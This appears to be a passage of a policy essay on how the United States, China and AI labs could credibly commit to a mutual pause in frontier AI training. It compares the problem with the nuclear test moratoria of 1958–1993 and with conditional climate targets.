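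Both of Snyder and Borghard's observations apply to AI. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" is too vague for voters to tell whether he has broken his word. If he signed a clear pause and later resumed development, voters who feared AI would punish him and those who wanted America to win would thank him, but both groups might have done the same without the promise.

Snyder and Borghard also argued that authoritarian governments don't see democratic audience costs the way the theory assumes. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* reports a 2026 experiment with 1,404 Americans in which people in the threatened country did recognise the costs the other side's leader would face. But the American public is a poor guide to how officials in Beijing would judge an American president.

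Beijing would also have to convince Washington, and Chinese voters can't remove Xi Jinping for breaking a promise. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats can still face audience costs if powerful insiders can punish them for backing down and foreigners can see this. A ruler who controls those insiders' careers and security has less to fear from them. Xi has no term limit and has purged senior officials and generals, so on Weeks's argument his word alone should carry less weight than that of a Chinese leader who shared power.

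Public opinion constrains Chinese leaders only loosely. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found in 2018 that Chinese leaders who backed down in a crisis could soften public disapproval, for example by appealing to China's image of itself as a peaceful nation. Xi could probably present an AI halt to his public this way. But a leader who can easily justify a change of course is less bound by his promises.

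### What would show a real intention to halt

Promises are easy to make, so a government that wants to convince its rival has to act as well. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to apply the four kinds of cost to AI. Its example of tying hands is a public commitment to test AI models, and its sunk costs include large investments in test facilities. Its instalment costs include accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres, and its reducible costs include investment in models whose workings people can understand.

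Most of these actions would show that a government takes safety seriously, but it could do all of them while racing to develop AI. Chip accounting comes closest to showing a halt. The table lists some actions that relate more directly to a halt.

| Act | Kind of cost | What a sincere government gives up | How a bluffer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law against frontier training | Tied hands | Freedom to resume quickly | Reinterpret the law or stop enforcing it |
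| Publish computing use regularly | Instalment | Commercial and military secrets | Leave out hidden data centres |
| Admit foreign inspectors | Instalment | Secrets, and some protection against theft | Train somewhere they can't go |
| Leave chips idle | Sunk | Income while the chips age | Switch them back on |
| Move chips abroad | Reducible | Control over the chips | Take them back, or buy more |

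An American law would bind a president more than a speech would, because Congress would have to vote publicly to repeal it. Congress could write the law so that the ban lapsed if inspectors reported a Chinese breach, which would let a president resume development without waiting for a vote. But presidents have found ways round similar laws. Patell and Guest describe how the US government argued in 2011 that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", so a 60-day limit on unauthorised military action did not apply. A later president could similarly argue that a large training run was not "frontier" training. A Chinese law would bind its government less, because the Communist Party controls the legislature that could repeal it.

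Inspectors make the other signals stronger, because a penalty for cheating works only if somebody can prove the cheating. If a government expels the inspectors, its rival knows the same day that something is wrong. But inspections may also let foreigners learn how the models work or where they are vulnerable, a tension between transparency and security that CSET warns about.

Leaving chips idle is expensive, but it is not very convincing evidence that a government will keep its promise to halt. If a government buys 100,000 chips for $30,000 each and they become obsolete in five years, leaving them unused for a year wastes $600 million, before counting lost income. A government that is bluffing loses the same amount and can restart the chips whenever it likes.

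A government can give its rival some protection by moving AI chips abroad. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. During a pause, the host could cut off any chips used to start a banned training run. A sincere government would lose little, because it could still use the chips to answer customers' requests and do safety research, while a government that was bluffing would lose the chips.

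The deposit has to be worth more to a bluffing government than racing alone, so it might have to include a large share of the country's best chips. Patell and Guest add that a strong enough country might take its chips back by force, and they think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. They expect several weaker measures to do more together than any one of them would alone.

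### Opening with a small step

A government can also reduce its risk by halting a little at a time. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed this for the Cold War in the early 1960s and called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a limited concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a deal, and invites its rival to respond with a similar step. If the rival does, the government makes a larger concession next. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds just firmly enough to restore the balance. It keeps enough strength that no single step puts it in danger. Mikhail Gorbachev made a much larger opening move of this sort in 1985, when he halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited Washington to join.

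In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing alone lowers a side's payoff from 1 to 0 and raises its rival's from 1 to 4. If the pause is divided into ten equal steps, each step lowers the payoff of the side that takes it by 0.1 and raises its rival's by 0.3. If Washington takes one step and Beijing does nothing, Washington loses 0.1, compared with 1 for a complete halt. If Beijing matches the step, both gain 0.2. Beijing would be 0.1 better off by not matching, but it would forgo 0.3 if matching would have led Washington to take another step.

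Washington must believe there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will match a halt, whether it halts all development or only a tenth of it. Small steps therefore don't lower the chance it needs, but they limit the loss if the rival doesn't follow and let Washington learn from each response before it risks more.

The method assumes that every step matters equally. If the final stretch of AI development decides who dominates, a rival could match nine steps and then refuse the tenth. The first step also has to be large enough for a rival to take seriously, since Quek's participants were mostly unmoved by small costs. Anthropic's six-week delay was about the size of an opening step, but the company did not invite anyone to match it.

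### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks small steps are not enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the day after Amodei's essay, Lifland (2026) instead proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States also tried to slow China down.

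Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, because he doesn't expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

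The group's model also suggests that smaller measures would cause only short delays. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates are uncertain and measure only delay. A step that causes little delay could still give a rival some information.

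A full halt would be a useful signal because a government bent on winning would hate it. It would also show that Washington believes in the danger, since the United States would be giving up progress before getting anything in return. Chinese officials who suspect that American warnings are meant to hold China back would have some reason to reconsider.

The main objection to halting first is that Washington would give up its bargaining power before the talks began. Once it has halted, it can no longer offer a halt in exchange for a Chinese one. China would be catching up every month without conceding anything, so its negotiators could stall by asking for more meetings and studies. Six months of delay could use up a six-month American lead.

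Patell and Guest answer the related complaint that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They argue that a country reassures a rival for its own benefit, and that at times in the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some of its ability to win a war. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show whether a government should halt before getting one.

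Under Lifland's plan, Washington could still bargain by threatening to resume AI development. The threat works only if Beijing expects Washington to carry it out, but the more convincingly Washington shows that it fears AI, the less Beijing will believe that it would resume. The plan's promise to resume as slowly as possible also makes the threat milder, though its effort to slow China down would give Beijing something else to lose.

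Washington could limit the stalling by announcing an end date. It might halt for 90 days and extend the halt only if China stopped too and admitted inspectors. Beijing could then not count on a long American halt while it kept building, and would have to choose between a joint pause and a race. But a short halt is also easier to fake. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a bluffing government would lose only 1.5 from a three-month halt, and would accept that loss for a chance to gain 3. Beijing would therefore have little reason to trust a 90-day halt unless it was backed by a law, inspectors or a deposit of chips.

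## The nuclear test moratoria

The United States and the Soviet Union both tried halting nuclear test explosions before they had a treaty, sometimes for a fixed term and sometimes until a rival tested. They made at least five such promises between 1958 and 1993, and each can be compared with what the country did when the condition failed.

### Two offers in 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet parliament decreed that the country would stop testing nuclear weapons, but that its government would be "free to act" as its security required if other nuclear powers went on testing. Four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Chinese premier a reason for the timing. Only the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had the bomb, he wrote in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958), so agreement was "relatively easy" but would become more complicated as other countries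 acquired it.

When the Soviet Union pledged in 1958 to stop testing, it did not mention that it had finished its most extensive series of tests only days earlier, or that the United States was about to begin one. Washington replied that the Soviet action offered no assurance against cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958). The Americans and the British kept testing. In a response forwarded to the United Nations by a Soviet diplomat, *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Arkadev, 1958), Khrushchev counted more than 30 American explosions between late April and late July and declared that they released the Soviet Union from its promise. The Soviet Union was testing again by late September.

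On 21 August 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the Soviet Union, finished a report in Geneva on how to detect nuclear tests. The next day, President Eisenhower made his own offer. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) said the United States would stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". It could then renew the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. The offer had a trigger, an end date and terms for renewal, which makes it more precise than any AI company's pledge so far.

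Khrushchev called a one-year halt meaningless, because a year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series of tests. American records lend his objection some support. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a warning to Eisenhower that a nine-month halt would look like a gap between series. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, then ordered preparations for a limited series from February 1960, according to his *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. But the Soviet halt was open to the same objection, since it had begun just after a series and lasted about six months.

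### A halt that nobody had promised

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), all three powers hurried through more tests in September and October. The Americans and British stopped when the talks opened on 31 October, but the Soviet Union kept testing into November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this relieved the United States of "any obligation" under its offer, but he kept the halt "for the time being" and urged Moscow to join. The Soviet Union then stopped, and none of the three tested openly for nearly three years.

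During this halt, the formal American promise weakened while the Soviet one became firmer. In August 1959 the Soviet government resolved not to test "if the Western Powers do not resume", and said that only a Western resumption would free it from this pledge, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months and then let it expire. On 29 December he announced that the United States was "free to resume" testing and promised only to give notice first, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959).

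France had never joined the moratorium, and it exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. Olivier, in *Western Summit Position Eroded By Test*, reported from Washington that many there thought this gave Russia "an excuse to resume testing". The Soviet pledge allowed that argument because it did not specify which countries counted as "the Western Powers", though France could hardly "resume" tests it had never begun. Moscow did not use the excuse at the time. Papers Past's *A-Test by France* reported that in April 1961, after the fourth French test, Soviet media complained but the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not raise it.

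On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it began on 1 September, although neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing. Moscow cited the Berlin crisis, which the White House (1961) called a "pretext". A week later American intelligence agencies wrote in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that Soviet generals wanted tests, especially for missile defences, and had been preparing sites for many months. The agencies thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it didn't, the leaders went ahead to look tough over Berlin, probably deciding in late July.

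These were an adversary's guesses about Soviet motives, but the evidence that the Soviet Union prepared in advance is stronger. It carried out more than 40 tests in two months, which it could not have done without preparation. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He said the United States could not keep its laboratories ready to test in case another country cheated, because top scientists would not go on preparing experiments that might never happen. He was justifying his own return to atmospheric testing, and he may have overstated the difficulty. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests during new talks, but said the country was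 keeping its "capability and readiness" to resume (Kennedy, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). That August the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space, but they continued testing underground.

### Gorbachev stops alone

In April 1985 the Soviet Union announced another halt, to begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. A Soviet letter to an American lobbying group suggested that Moscow would cancel the halt unless the United States also stopped testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. The Reagan administration did not stop, but Mikhail Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt through 1986. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, nearly 19 months after the halt began.

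In December 1985 Gorbachev, who was offering to stop testing if America did, proposed new talks on a complete test ban. The White House replied that a ban was "a long-term objective", to be reached alongside deep arms cuts and much better verification, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. President Reagan also set a condition on two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. In January 1987 he asked the Senate to approve them on condition that they would not take effect until they were verifiable.

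von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, writes that pressure from the Soviet military forced Gorbachev to allow tests again. As a piece of graduated reciprocation, the halt failed, because the American government never matched it. But von Hippel, a physicist who later worked in the Clinton White House, also credits it with a substantial effect on Western public opinion. Democrats in Congress pressed Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, to end testing if other countries did. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a one-year halt, which Boris Yeltsin confirmed after the Soviet Union broke up, calling again on the United States to join. This time Congress responded, over the president's objections.

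### The 1992 law and China's test

Bush reluctantly signed the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment in October 1992. It stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 for limited purposes, mainly safety and reliability. It also required all American testing to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then.

Thomas Graham, who was acting head of the US arms control agency in 1993, writes in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) that earlier drafts of the escape clause would have ended the halt if "Russia" tested, and that the sponsors changed this to "another nation" as a concession to the White House. The White House opposed the law and hoped that a Chinese test would release the United States from it. The law's opponents therefore wanted the condition to cover more countries, whereas narrowing the condition would be a sign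 of sincerity in an AI company's pledge.

Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, had to decide whether to use the 15 tests. Most of his officials wanted to. Graham argued that the tests would lead Russia and France to resume testing and wreck a 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. He added that the armed forces did not want to buy the safety devices the tests were for. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, reviewed the plans and sided with him. On 3 July Clinton extended the halt, warning that if another nation broke it he would order preparations for tests and ask Congress to approve them.

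Two months later, American satellites detected preparations for a test in China. Cabinet members met in early September knowing that both the law and Clinton's policy depended on nobody else testing. Graham recalls that Les Aspin, the defence secretary, broke the silence: "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Everyone agreed. In May, Aspin had argued for the 15 tests, but he had since changed his mind even though the case for testing now looked stronger. China tested in October, and the United States did not resume testing.

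Graham, who was on the winning side, attributes the outcome to national pride. The reasons he had given in the spring explain it at least as well. The United States had little to learn from more tests and risked losing a treaty if it held them.

France also broke its halt, in 1995. President Jacques Chirac announced eight tests while promising to help finish a test ban treaty the next year, according to The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm*. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and Clinton and 65 other leaders signed it that day. Von Hippel wrote 23 years later that only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested since.

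The treaty has never taken effect. It requires American ratification, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents thought the United States would comply while others cheated. The halt in testing therefore rests on national policies. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Taken literally, "equal" would allow an American explosion only after a foreign one, but Trump did not say what evidence of a foreign test he would accept.

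### Conditions and behaviour

No outside body ever decided whether a condition had been met. Each government judged for itself.

| Promise to halt | Condition | What rivals did | What the promiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | Other nuclear powers stop | Went on testing | Tested again in about six months |
| United States, October 1958 | Soviet Union does not test | Tested in November | Kept the halt |
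| Soviet Union, August 1959 | Western powers do not resume | US and Britain kept the halt; France tested | Tested from September 1961 |
| Soviet Union, August 1985 | United States follows | Went on testing | Kept the halt for nearly 19 months |
| United States, July 1993 | No other nation tests | China tested in October | Kept the halt |

In four of the five cases, a rival's conduct released the government from its promise, but the government resumed testing within the year in only one of them. The worst breach came in the fifth case, when the Soviet Union broke its promise while its main rivals were keeping theirs. Whether a government had tests it badly wanted to carry out predicted its behavior better than whether its rivals had kept their side. The Soviet Union had such tests in 1961, while the United States had none in 1993.

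Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that AI developers might behave the same way. A lab that sees little to gain from its next model could keep pausing after a rival cheats, and a lab with a training run ready could break a pause that everyone else is honouring.

### Detecting a breach

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, if it is above ground, scatters radioactive debris. In 1958, experts thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. AI training sends no comparable signal beyond the data centre. Outsiders can see the building and perhaps how much electricity it uses, but the same chips might be training a model or answering customers' questions.

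Even good detection did not produce a treaty covering underground tests. After new test explosions in October 1958, American officials wrongly came to doubt the experts' figures. They wanted inspectors to visit sites where an apparent earthquake might have been a bomb. They first asked for 20 visits a year and might eventually have accepted five or six, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Khrushchev later explained that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind in AI could refuse inspectors for the same reason.

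In 1961, the Soviet Union announced its breach of the moratorium before carrying it out. It had hidden its preparations, which the moratorium did not forbid. Eisenhower had also continued laboratory research and development throughout the American halt. A pause on large training runs would leave a similar gap, since researchers could keep improving algorithms and collecting data, then begin a run soon after the pause ended.

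Inspectors would have one advantage with AI because a frontier training run takes weeks or months, while a nuclear test gives its results at once. By the time a rival's instruments detect the explosion, the tester already has the data. If inspectors found a secret training run halfway through, the other side could still respond before the model was finished, although even a half-trained model would be of some use.

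### Who pays and how many must stop

The American government owned its nuclear laboratories, and nobody sold test results to customers. The laboratories still had an interest in testing, and the government gave them money in return for their agreement to stop. Von Hippel recalls Al Narath, director of the Sandia laboratory, telling O'Leary in effect that the laboratories could accept not testing if it paid as well as testing did. The White House then kept the weapons programme's budget at or above $3.6 billion a year. Much of the money went into supercomputers and experiments that let scientists check warheads without exploding them.

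A government could offer AI companies the same bargain, paying for safety research during a pause, but it would cost far more. Anthropic's share sale alone raised $81 billion, more than 22 years of that budget floor, ignoring inflation. Anthropic's investors also expect it to grow, which no shareholder expected of Sandia. In a mutual pause, though, each lab could keep selling its existing models without fear that a rival would release a better one, so it would lose less than a lab that stopped alone.

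An AI pause can look easier or harder to arrange than the nuclear test moratorium, depending on who has to agree. If the US and Chinese governments each ordered their labs to stop, two decisions would cover most frontier development, compared with three in 1958. If companies have to agree among themselves, at least half a dozen would be involved, and new ones can emerge faster than new nuclear powers did. France set up its atomic energy commission in 1945 and tested its first bomb 15 years later, according to *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it was competing with the leading labs.

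### Whether a halt lets a rival catch up

In 1962 Kennedy gave figures for tests of one megaton or more, a category in which he said the Soviet Union had made major gains. The United States had carried out 20 such tests before the halt. The Soviet Union had carried out 16 before the autumn of 1961, then 14 more in two months, for a total of 30. It had overtaken the United States while the United States was keeping its word. Kennedy said these tests had not given the Soviet Union overall superiority, but he feared that another series might if the West stood still.

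By 1993 the United States had carried out 1,030 of the more than 2,056 nuclear tests in history, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing, Never Again*. American scientists told the cabinet that the stockpile would be safe and reliable for at least ten years even if they did nothing. One Chinese test could not change much. Stopping tests did not erode the American lead either, because a country that was behind needed its own tests to catch up.

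AI in 2026 looks more like nuclear weapons in 1961 than in 1993, because the technology is changing quickly and each new generation of models can far outperform the last. In January, Hassabis estimated that Chinese companies were about six months behind. A single secret training run could therefore matter far more than China's 1993 nuclear test did, and an American president would find it much harder to ignore.

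## Climate targets that rose only if others acted

Around the time of the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, several governments promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a fixed amount by 2020 whatever others did, and by more if others made similar efforts. Unlike a decision to test a nuclear weapon, an emissions cut can be any size, so each government could commit to some cuts immediately and hold back further cuts to bargain with.

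### The European Union's offer of 30 per cent

In 2007 European Union (EU) leaders committed the bloc to cutting emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. This target became law after 2008. According to EUbusiness, the leaders also promised a 30 per cent cut if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". Before the summit, the European Commission (2009), the EU's executive, described the higher target as part of an "ambitious and comprehensive international agreement".

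Copenhagen produced no such agreement, only an accord under which countries listed their own targets. The EU endorsed the accord on 28 January 2010 and kept its offer open. According to IISD's *EU Formally Indicates Support for Copenhagen Accord* (2010), the offer depended on other major emitters taking on "their fair share" of the effort. Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, said the move to 30 per cent "remains conditional on others showing similar ambition", edie reported.

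None of these phrases contains a number, and what counts as comparable depends on the measure. The Climate Change Authority, which advises the Australian government, gives an example in *Global Action and Australia's Role* (2014). The United States had promised to cut its emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels, which is 20 per cent below 2000 levels. The same 17 per cent cut from 2005 levels would put Australia only 10 per cent below 2000 levels.

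The EU's own governments decided whether others had done enough. If "comparable" meant a similar percentage, other countries' pledges fell well short. The Authority cites a 2012 estimate that developed countries' pledges would together cut emissions by 12 to 18 per cent from 1990 levels. That total includes the EU's own cut, so the rest were probably offering less.

The Commission later studied options for going beyond 20 per cent, taking account of strained public finances and a shrinking economy. So the EU considered cost as well as what other countries did. In February 2014 it was still offering to raise its 2020 target to 30 per cent, but it never did.

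The offer also gave other countries, including the United States and China, little reason to change their energy policies. The EU produced 10.9 per cent of the world's emissions in 2009, so cutting its emissions by another ten percentage points would have lowered the world total by only about 1 per cent.

Smaller countries made similar offers. According to the Authority's February 2014 list of targets, Norway promised to cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1990 levels, or by 40 per cent if its conditions were met, and New Zealand promised 5 per cent, or 10 to 20 per cent with conditions. In 2009 Japan made a conditional offer of 25 per cent below 1990 levels, but after the 2011 nuclear disaster it replaced this with a much weaker target of 3.8 per cent below 2005 levels. Nobody appears to have counted how many conditional targets took effect, but the EU, Australia, Norway and New Zealand were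 still at their lower figures when the Authority drew up its list.

### Australia's ladder

Australia set out its conditions in far more detail than the EU. In December 2008 its government promised to cut emissions to 5 per cent below 2000 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did, and to as much as 15 per cent below if there was a suitable international agreement. In May 2009 it added a 25 per cent target for a more ambitious agreement. NS Energy's *Australia sets new targets for reducing carbon pollution* (2009) reported that the government planned a special review to judge whether an agreement met the terms for 25 per cent.

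The table summarises the conditions and the Authority's 2014 verdict on each. Scientists measure greenhouse gas in the air in parts per million (ppm), and a lower figure means less warming.

| Cut from 2000 levels | What other countries had to do | Verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | No condition to judge |
| More than 5% | Make their targets and actions clear and credible; settle how to count emissions and trade carbon credits | Met |
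| 15% | Put the world on track for 510–540 ppm; developed countries together cut 15–25% from 1990 levels; large developing economies restrain emissions substantially | Unclear |
| 25% | Put the world on track for 450 ppm or lower; developed countries together cut at least 25%; large developing economies get 20% below their expected emissions | Not met |

The Authority found that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had been met, because every major emitter had put forward a 2020 target and countries had agreed in 2011 on how to measure and check each other's emissions. Several industry groups, including the Business Council of Australia, disagreed, arguing that large developing economies had not yet committed to substantial restraint and that developed countries had not matched Australia. The Authority replied that these were conditions for 15 and 25 per cent, not for going beyond 5.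 It also met many people who wrongly thought the policy required a legally binding treaty.

The Authority wrote that different readers "legitimately might come to different conclusions" about the 15 per cent target. Studies estimated that the world was on track for about 550 ppm, just outside the required range, but with wide uncertainty. The minimum cut the policy required from developed countries fell within the estimated range of 12 to 18 per cent. The 25 per cent target was easier to judge because even the most favourable estimate fell short.

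Besides the conditions, the Authority considered fairness, cost and how much Australia could influence others, and recommended a cut of at least 15 per cent. It wanted to add four percentage points of credit that Australia had earned by beating an earlier target, and thought Australia could achieve the total of 19 per cent "at manageable cost" (*Australia's 2020 and 2030 goals*).

### How the government responded

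By then the government had changed. The Liberal leader Tony Abbott became prime minister in September 2013. In opposition he had supported the whole range of targets, according to The Fifth Estate, which cites a letter he wrote to the previous prime minister in 2010. But in November 2013 he said his government had made "one commitment and one commitment only", to cut emissions by 5 per cent, SBS reported in *Only target to cut CO2 is 5%: Abbott*.

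His environment minister, Greg Hunt, said the government would review the target in 2015 and raise it only if other countries made genuine, comparable and binding commitments. He said the policy had always been to consider further action in 2015. But *Is Australia shirking its international climate commitments?*, published in The Conversation, pointed out that the published conditions included no date and did not require binding commitments. The new test came shortly after the Authority argued in a draft report that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had probably been met.

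The government had also set aside A$3.2 billion to buy emissions cuts and indicated that it would add nothing if this failed to deliver even the 5 per cent, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Australia Backtracking On Promising Progress* (2013). AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014) reported that the government had already introduced a bill to abolish the Authority when it published its final review in February 2014. Hunt kept the target at 5 per cent and put off any change until 2015. The Authority survived, and in a later report it repeated that Australia had met its own conditions for going beyond 5 per cent.

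Abbott could argue that he had broken no promise. His predecessors had written that the government "will not increase" the target beyond 5 per cent until certain conditions were met, which did not commit it to an increase once they were. Similarly, a lab that says it will continue unless its rivals stop has not promised to stop if they do. The 15 per cent promise had a similar gap in its original form, since a government that offers "up to" 15 per cent can deliver 5.

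In March 2015 China asked Australia, through the UN climate secretariat, to define the "international action" on which its higher targets depended. China also questioned whether the conditions were fair. Australia would cut its emissions by 15 per cent from 2000 levels only if developed countries together cut theirs by 15 to 25 per cent from 1990 levels. China calculated that, counting emissions from land use, Australia's cut would be only 9.7 per cent from 1990 levels. UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to* (2015) shows no answer by 1 April, though Australia had two more months to reply.

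At a UN session that June, delegates again asked Australia about its conditions, and its ambassador presented the 2020 target as 5 per cent. In August the Australian Government submitted its plan for the Paris climate agreement and described its 2020 commitment simply as a 5 per cent cut. It appears to have dropped the higher targets without declaring that the conditions had failed.

### Three explanations for an untriggered pledge

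A conditional pledge can fail to take effect because others did not meet its condition, because the condition was too vague to judge, or because the pledger did not want to act. Australia's higher targets include an example of each, which helps show what evidence distinguishes them.

The 25 per cent target was not triggered because others had not done enough. The pledger had fixed a number in advance, and the result missed it on any reasonable estimate. The Authority's conclusion supports this, because the Authority wanted a stronger target and had no reason to set the bar high.

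Vagueness explains the 15 per cent target better. If careful, impartial people read the same condition, look at the same data and still disagree, the wording is at fault. Numbers don't always prevent such disagreement. Whether the 510–540 ppm range would be met depended on what countries did after 2020, which nobody could know in 2014. A pledger that wants a usable condition should choose something outsiders can measure when the decision is due.

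Australia stayed at 5 per cent because its government was unwilling to go even a little further. Abbott's government added a requirement and a date just as the old condition was being met, and tried to abolish the body that judged whether it was met. A government has no need to rewrite a condition that is still unmet, because it can wait. It would be similar evidence against Anthropic if the company made the terms of its June 2026 pledge harder to meet or refused an outside judge.

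Abbott's defenders could reply that the previous government had created the Authority and that voters had since chosen a different climate policy. That is a fair reason to doubt the Authority's neutrality, but the published text supports its reading of the conditions for the "beyond 5 per cent" target. The election matters more for interpreting the original offer. The earlier government may have meant what it said. In April 2013 it still called 5 per cent "the floor, not the ceiling", and it lost power before the Authority had reported. A sincere pledge can become worthless if someone else is in charge when its condition is met.

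The EU's offer is harder to classify. The developed countries' totals suggest that others had not met the condition, but no outside body ruled on it and "comparable" was open to interpretation. EU governments may also have been glad to wait because of the cost of a bigger cut during a recession. Showing that the condition stopped them would require evidence that they had prepared to make the cut, such as a law that raised the target automatically once others reached a stated level.

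### Conditional targets under the Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate plan and updates it every five years. *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (Climate Policy, 2019) reports that 136 plans depend at least partly on outside support, such as money or technology. Pauw and colleagues, whose study the article describes, analysed 168 plans, so about four in five had such conditions.

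These conditions differ from the EU's and Australia's. A developing country typically offers to cut more if richer countries help to pay, whatever its competitors do about their own emissions. Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached* says the conditions could make the agreement fairer by drawing more support to poor countries that have done little to cause climate change. But if the money doesn't come, the extra cuts may not either. The plans also often define their conditions poorly, so a donor may not know how much it would have to give.

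Few national plans under the Paris Agreement depend on what other countries do. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, argue that this lack of conditions encourages free riding, and propose that countries make binding commitments that depend on each other. Jörg Oechssler had earlier helped to test a mechanism in which each person states how many contributors it would take for them to join. Both replace a vague phrase such as "comparable efforts" with a condition that can be worked out from the other parties' commitments.

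It is less clear whether conditional offers persuade anyone abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Only unconditional pledges increased public support for ambitious climate policy in other countries. Countries asking for money or technology gained foreign support only when they combined their conditional pledge with an ambitious unconditional one. Governments may respond differently from the public, but at talks in Bonn in June 2014, negotiators from developing countries were "deeply disappointed" by the conditions that developed countries had attached to raising their targets, according to Third World Network.

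### Why a training pause is different

A country that cuts its emissions alone still does some good, because every tonne it avoids reduces warming a little. Rivals with cheaper energy may take some of its trade, but it can loosen its policy later with little permanent loss. The EU and Australia could therefore accept an unconditional target. An AI developer that halts alone may permanently lose its lead without averting the danger, so AI developers have a better reason than climate negotiators to make their pledges conditional.

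AI labs may also get more in return for a conditional pledge than countries could for a climate target. Australia produced about 1.3 per cent of the world's emissions, so raising its target from a 5 to a 15 per cent cut would have changed the world total by roughly 0.13 per cent. A halt by one of the few labs at the frontier would be worth far more to its competitors, who might give up something to get it.

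But the condition for an AI pause would be harder to judge. Countries report their emissions every year under shared rules, and Australia still argued for years about whether others had done enough. Labs have no agreed measure of how fast a rival is moving, and they might have only months to decide. A lab could still copy the two-part promise by committing unconditionally to steps that would barely reduce its lead, such as giving outside evaluators access, and making only the pause conditional.

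## Writing the conditions: what starts, breaks and ends a mutual pause

Australia wrote out its climate conditions in some detail, but careful readers still disagreed about whether other countries had met them. People who draft AI agreements have even less to measure, but since 2024 they have produced at least five proposals that define what rivals must do.

MIRI, the non-profit behind the pledge to march on Washington, has published the most complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the text an example of such an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say that the treaty's numbers are guesses and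 that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

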